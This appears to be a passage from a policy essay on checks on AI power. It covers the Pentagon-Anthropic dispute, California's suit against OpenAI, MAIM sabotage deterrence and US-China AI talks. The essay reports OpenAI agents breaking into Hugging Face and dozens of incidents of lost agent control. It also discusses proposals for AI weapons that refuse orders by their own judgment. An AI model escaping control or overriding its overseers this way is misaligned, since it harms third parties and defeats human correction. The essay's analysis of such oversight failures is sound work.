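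The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it can't bar them from all dealings with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

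The ruling's direct effect is fairly limited, since any company can lose a customer, but its reasoning could matter more. The judges accepted that the department could exclude Anthropic because the company might build its own limits into Claude. Forethought hopes that limits built into the technology would survive a leader's attempt to remove them. If the ruling stands, a government could exclude a supplier because the supplier seemed likely to provide that protection.

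The government had some reason to fear this, because a supplier that secretly controlled an army's AI could stage a coup itself. But the government had little evidence that Anthropic was more likely to do so than its competitors. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

Even Judge Lin did not require the department to accept Anthropic's limits. Her ruling protected Anthropic, but it did not protect anyone from surveillance because the department was still free to choose another supplier.

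### What the other AI firms and their employees did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Altman said the contract prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. He asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. But the contract language that OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied the limits on weapons to existing law and department policy, which the department can partly rewrite. Amodei, who had just lost the business that OpenAI won, called its safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

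This is close to what Weingast's model predicts when a ruler can single out one group. The government didn't need to bribe OpenAI, because the business Anthropic lost was reward enough. The Washington court's order in April shows that attacking one company at a time also helps the government because judges may regard the harm as contained.

OpenAI said publicly that it opposed the supply chain designation, and it may have believed that its contract protected the same principles Anthropic was defending. The timing therefore doesn't prove that it abandoned Anthropic for money. OpenAI also couldn't have stopped the Pentagon by refusing unless Google and xAI had refused too. Both had received awards like Anthropic's in July 2025, so the government could probably have turned to one of them.

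Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking both companies to refuse the same two uses. They warned that the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. They were trying to assure each company that the other would refuse too, but the letter did not prevent OpenAI's deal.

Support was much broader in court. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies backed Anthropic in San Francisco, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington. The Washington docket lists 15 briefs for Anthropic at the main stage of the case and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and four technology trade associations.

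No competing frontier developer filed in its own name in Washington, but Microsoft, which sells Claude to its customers, backed Anthropic in San Francisco. Companies may have preferred to act through trade associations because a government can't easily punish a whole industry.

The trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or fair procedure. This is good evidence that companies will help a rival when the government threatens something they all need, but much weaker evidence that they will defend the public. A firm can want protection from sudden blacklisting and still sell the Pentagon whatever it asks for. The companies did more to defend Anthropic's right to refuse than to join its refusal.

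### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments also need to restrain AI firms. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a *public nuisance*, a legal term for interference with rights the public shares. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

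OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. Anthropic and Meta did report incidents, but neither reported an attack by some 700 agents that lasted two and a half days.

The state's investigation has already produced information that rivals could not easily have obtained. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These figures come from the state's complaint, which no court has tested, and the two counts may be based on different definitions. Still, a state can demand answers by subpoena, while METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic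 invited it.

The fines could be trivial for OpenAI or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total would be about $265,000 if each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, but $5 billion if the court counted one for each of a million Californian users. California courts have sometimes counted this way. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over its marketing of surgical mesh because judges counted well over 100,000 misleading communications separately. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for safety than a fine.

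The federal government is in a more awkward position because it is also a major customer. It should want AI companies to accept more limits when it regulates them, but it has demanded fewer when buying for the military. A government that depends on a supplier might overlook the supplier's safety failures, and the supplier might then overlook the government's abuses. This would be collusion even if neither side proposed it. The White House accord has no legal force, so it would do little to prevent this.

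Public evidence doesn't show such a bargain, but the risk of one is a good reason for more than one government to be able to act. California doesn't need OpenAI's models to fight a war. Florida, whose politics are very different, sued OpenAI in June over alleged harms to users, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)). The federal government may try to limit what states can do. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Bonta's case is less exposed because it relies on general nuisance and unfair business practice laws.

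States can also abuse their power over companies, so it matters whether they have to prove their accusations before they punish a company. Bonta must persuade a court before OpenAI pays anything, but Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment several days before the department produced its four-page memo.

### The objection that nobody elected the firms

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said "unelected tech executives" should not determine the future of the armed forces. His objection is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can remove Amodei. A firm that blocks surveillance could later block an investigation into its own taxes, or withhold help from a US ally its executives dislike.

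The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). In its view, Anthropic was claiming the right to make decisions that belonged to elected officials.

The best reply is that refusing to take part in something is different from forbidding others to do it. A doctor who won't assist at an execution doesn't abolish the death penalty. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. Even Thayer (2026), who filed the only brief on the government's side in Washington, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful uses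 of it.

Both sides agree that Anthropic could stop supplying the department, but they disagree about whether it could continue and set conditions. As long as the department has other suppliers, setting a condition is little different from refusing, because the department can reject the terms and buy elsewhere. But if only one company made AI good enough for the task, or if every capable company agreed to refuse, refusing would amount to a veto.

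An AI firm's refusal to cooperate with a government is hardest to justify when the government can't get around it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI firms will restrain governments, because those are the refusals that would work.

Firms can partly avoid this problem by refusing only what the law already forbids. If they all declined to spy on people without a warrant where the law requires one, they would be enforcing a rule made by elected legislators, and a court could correct them if they misread it. Anthropic's two limits went beyond existing law, so the company could defend them on grounds of conscience and Claude's unreliability, but couldn't claim a democratic mandate. Congress could supply that mandate by writing such limits into law. The Pentagon then couldn't avoid them by changing suppliers, and the firms wouldn't need a pact that might itself be illegal.

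A harder case is an AI system that refuses an order by itself. Forethought wants autonomous military systems to disobey some orders, as a human soldier might, even when a leader insists that the orders are legal. This would give the model, and indirectly whoever trained it, some control over whether an order is carried out.

AI leaders argued publicly about giving power to AI itself in November 2026, after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think people should often let superintelligent AI make decisions. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said humans should stay in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

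A robot does not govern anyone by refusing to fire on a peaceful crowd. But legislators should be able to read and change the rules it follows. If they can't, the objection to unelected executives constraining a government will also apply to the executives' models.

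## Whether states could deter one another from seizing a lead

No court can order a state to stop building AI that would let it dominate other countries, so its rivals would have to stop it themselves. The best-known plan for this relies on sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's AI chief.

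Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Rivals would fear a state about to build it, because the state could subdue them if it kept control of the AI, and the AI might kill everyone if it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this has little reason to start the project.

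### From detection to sabotage

The plan begins with rivals spying on one another to detect an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next AI. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.

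Rivals also make clear in advance that they would not tolerate a recursion and how they would respond to one. If a state goes ahead anyway, they start with covert measures, such as bribing an insider to corrupt the training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong without interference, so the state might not realise it had been sabotaged. Rivals then move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The state can back down at any point, and may prefer inspections to losing its data centres.

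| Step | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radar spot missiles within minutes | Spies judge how far a rival's research has got |
| Threat | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before the rival's AI is ready |
| Action | Destruction of cities | Anything from corrupted data to missile strikes on data centres |
| Response | Neither side attacks first | The target stops, negotiates, or rebuilds and tries again |

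Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They see advantages in this, because a saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers the reliance on pre-emption a basic flaw. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM works only if a first strike succeeds.

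Both sides would also have to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 for a similar reason. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to bury or fortify their largest data centres, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They recommend security that would stop terrorists from stealing a model but would not keep out the most capable states. Developers are instead strengthening their security. Anthropic's security fixes during its autumn delay, for example, make theft harder and probably sabotage too.

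### Red lines and hidden projects

AI research may never produce an event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a salami-slicing problem. If the United States approaches superintelligence in many small steps, no single step gives China an obvious occasion to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a clear enough line, and that vague threats can also deter. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified exactly what would trigger a military response.

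Events in 2026 support the critics. Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, but people still took part in that research, so it was not a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define one. China made no public threats over it, though it may have made private ones. A rival waiting for full automation before responding would have to decide at each stage, such as 90% or 95%, whether the research was close enough.

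A treaty could set a clearer trigger. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said the signatories should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, a proposal that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses alongside MAIM. States could recognise a breach of an agreed limit more easily than they could tell when a rival had automated too much research, but they would first have to agree on the limit.

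States would also have to detect a rival's attempt to seize a lead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the plan assumes. Satellite images, for example, can't show whether a data centre's chips have switched from serving customers to automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI that improves itself through such research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, while one critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks.

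The difference matters because detection is slow. If spies took four months to recognise a six-month recursion, about as long as METR's review of Anthropic's July models took to appear, their government would have two months left to choose a target, attack it and find out whether the attack had worked. The same delay in a two-year recursion would leave 20 months.

### When sabotage is too weak or too dangerous

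Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state whose rivals threaten to attack its AI project loses about as much by giving in as by refusing. Giving in means abandoning the project, which is also what the state would lose if it refused and its rivals attacked.

For example, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, that the project costs 5, and that sabotage stops it with probability *q*. Racing pays if

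(1 − q) × 100 > 5,

so the threat deters the state only if sabotage works more than 95% of the time. If sabotage also does 20 worth of other damage, for instance by destroying power stations, racing pays if

(1 − q) × 100 > 5 + 20q.

Sabotage then has to work only about 79% of the time. Harsher sabotage deters better, but it also looks more like an act of war.

A state can usually rebuild after an attack. A six-month setback would erase a four-month lead, but a state two years ahead would still be in front after several such setbacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might keep racing. They want MAIM to give states some years to negotiate agreements that both sides can verify. Meanwhile, the racing state would have to spend heavily on defences, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

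In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft is probably less likely to start a war than any other kind of sabotage, but it leaves two states with a dangerous model instead of one.

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country facing sabotage can deter it. They cite a 2018 US policy review as leaving open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Poor intelligence would make a crisis worse, since each side would be looking for signs that the other was about to seize a lead.

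Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and that clearer threats would reduce them. They are partly right, because China could consider sabotage whether or not an American paper proposed it. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend developing more cyberweapons for use against AI projects and leaving data centres exposed. Both would make a first strike easier, so the plan adds some danger.

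Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the dispute:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States built superintelligence
- if so, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months
- if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and their product is 42%. The other 17 percentage points are the chance that an attack causes the delay but the United States does not back down, which may be the most dangerous outcome. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who favours MAIM should estimate how likely that outcome is.

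Two proposals from 2026 would protect AI projects from attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, to disperse and harden their data centres, and to prepare society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in small steps, so that neither country has to choose between striking and submitting. If that is right, resilience is clearly safer than MAIM. If one country could pull far ahead within months, however, hardening its data centres would remove its rival's last chance to stop it. The rival would then have to rely on its nuclear weapons, which might no longer be a deterrent.

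### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states that understood their own interests would not race to build superintelligence. They assume, as supporters of an American race do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival.

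If both are true, rivals have reason to attack before the project is complete. A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they learned how, the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat China's armed forces could probably overpower the rest of the American government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would race either way. Read in the way their text requires, their example has these payoffs:

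| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably cheat. Even quite poor inspections could therefore be good enough.

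That conclusion depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will race unless inspections can reduce the 20% to below 10%. If officials put the risk of losing control at 2%, inspections would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 2%, which current methods can't do. Weak verification is therefore enough only for governments that already believe racing is very dangerous.

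The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that states want only security. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, winning safely at 12 and disaster at 0. If its rival holds back, the government will still race when it thinks the chance of disaster is below one sixth, or about 17%. If both governments think this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. According to a second-hand summary on the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a RAND report finds that this is the more common case under realistic assumptions.

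The danger of attack is uncertain too, because a nuclear-armed leader might deter its rivals from sabotage. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might gamble on a limited strike. If rivals find such a strike too risky, MAIM's threat of sabotage is not credible, and the danger of attack, one of three in *The Manhattan Trap*, no longer applies.

The argument works against anyone who claims both that superintelligence would be decisive and that a race to build it would be safe. But a government can accept every premise and still prefer a 10% risk of disaster to a 20% risk of subjugation. The argument also does not apply to ordinary competition for better technology, which Katzke and Futerman do not oppose.

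### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official discussions. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called that agreement a "modest deliverable". In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

One obstacle to cooperation between the United States and China is that they worry about different things. Chinese officials and researchers have more often stressed threats to social stability and state security, including chatbots that give answers the censors would block. In NewsTimes' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says cooperation is even harder without a shared view of the problem.

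Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, 2026). But neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*).

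Each country can also threaten to withhold something the other needs, which is milder than sabotage. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States had eased its controls on some AI chips, and that China had suspended its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. Either could reimpose its controls, but they would probably take effect too slowly to stop a project that already had its chips.

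Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next round of talks in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), though Xinhua's announcement kept the old term. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described the summit as "short on breakthroughs".

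The incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US government could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they communicated. But neither the US nor China has announced a limit on AI training, an inspection or a red line, so the channel doesn't yet restrain either of them.

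### Whether a larger American lead would help

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the May summit that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the same day, similarly argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It also argues that a close race would discourage safety measures. Anthropic wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening chip controls, stopping distillation and selling more American AI abroad.

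Anthropic would benefit from all of these policies, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and help it find customers. The race model described earlier independently supports one part of its case, that a comfortable lead gives the leader more room for caution. But the history of nuclear negotiations is evidence against this part, since the superpowers cooperated only once they were closer to parity.

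The size of the advantage from the proposed lead would also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI capability doubles once a year, a lead of 12 to 24 months makes the leader two to four times as capable. If it doubles every three months, the leader is 16 to 256 times as capable. Anthropic says an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would attack rather than accept such a gap. China might tolerate the smaller advantage but would have good reason to sabotage a project expected to produce the larger one.

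### Denying AI to third countries

The United States and China might find it easier to agree on limits for others than for themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states license every sale of advanced chips and track where the chips go. The chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them without permission. The stated aim is to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states, which would protect nearly everyone. But the two governments could use the same system to keep Brazil or Vietnam dependent on their AI, which would be collusion against outsiders.

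The United States and China now compete to supply AI to other countries. Anthropic warns that cheap Chinese models and Huawei data centres could spread through poorer countries, and wants American companies to reach those markets first. To deny AI to a third country, the United States would have to refuse it chips and services, and China would have to stop its developers from publishing strong models for anyone to download. Each would lose sales and would have to trust the other not to take them. Denying access would also get harder every year, as the falling costs that Sytsma describes brought strong AI within reach of more countries.

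The clearest sign of such a pact would be a country losing both suppliers at once. If the United States refused to sell chips to Saudi Arabia and Huawei then turned down the order, commercial motives would not easily explain it. Each government might also press its own partners, as the superpowers did to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or warn the other about smugglers. A restriction by only one side would be weak evidence of a pact. For example, Anthropic says Chinese developers have started to keep their best models to themselves, but they can earn more that way.

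A pact against terrorists alone would not be evidence of collusion, but one that also covered ordinary governments would be suspicious, especially if those governments had no say in the rules and got no access to civilian AI in return.

### What a foreign threat leaves undone at home

China would sabotage an American AI project to protect itself. If either government used AI to monitor its own citizens without alarming the other, MAIM would give the other no reason to act. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but they present this as a danger of one state dominating the world. A government could build much of such a system with models far short of superintelligence.

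Some of the measures that support MAIM could strengthen a government against its own people. With a register of every advanced chip, it could see which companies and universities were able to run powerful models, and if it could shut down chips remotely, it could disable a critic's systems. Racing also carries domestic risks, because a secret, hurried project gives legislators little chance to decide who should control the result. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, add that a state which won the race might not remain internally stable.

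In the past, though, foreign threats sometimes helped people at home. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed money and soldiers for war had to bargain with the subjects who could supply them. In 1297 Edward I of England, short of money for a war with France, reaffirmed Magna Carta and promised not to levy certain taxes without the realm's consent. In 1918, after millions of men had fought in the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

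Other rulers responded to the same pressure with force. In the 1650s the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia used soldiers to collect taxes that local assemblies had refused, and Peter the Great conscripted Russian serfs. War seems to have led to rights mainly where people could withhold something the ruler could not easily take.

AI could remove much of that leverage. Suppose ordinary taxpayers and soldiers provide 80% of a state's war effort. If half of them refuse, the state loses 40% of that effort. If AI and robots take over most of the work and people provide only 5%, the state loses just 2.5% when half of them refuse. A foreign threat would still force the government to bargain, but with the owners of chips, models and power stations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was an early example of such bargaining. Anthropic happened to ask for limits that would have protected the public, but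 another supplier might ask for lower taxes.

For now, though, competition with a foreign rival may even give more leverage to engineers, taxpayers and towns that could host data centres.

Foreign rivalry can also restrain governments by making them protect their reputations, which depends less on a ruler's need for workers. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation was helping communist propaganda, and two years later the Court ruled against segregated schools. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted commitments on human rights while seeking recognition of Europe's post-war borders. AI powers that compete for allies might make similar concessions, as long as they still need something from those allies. But the Helsinki commitments mattered largely because dissidents in Moscow and Prague organised around them, and a government that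 used AI to read everyone's messages could stop such groups from forming.
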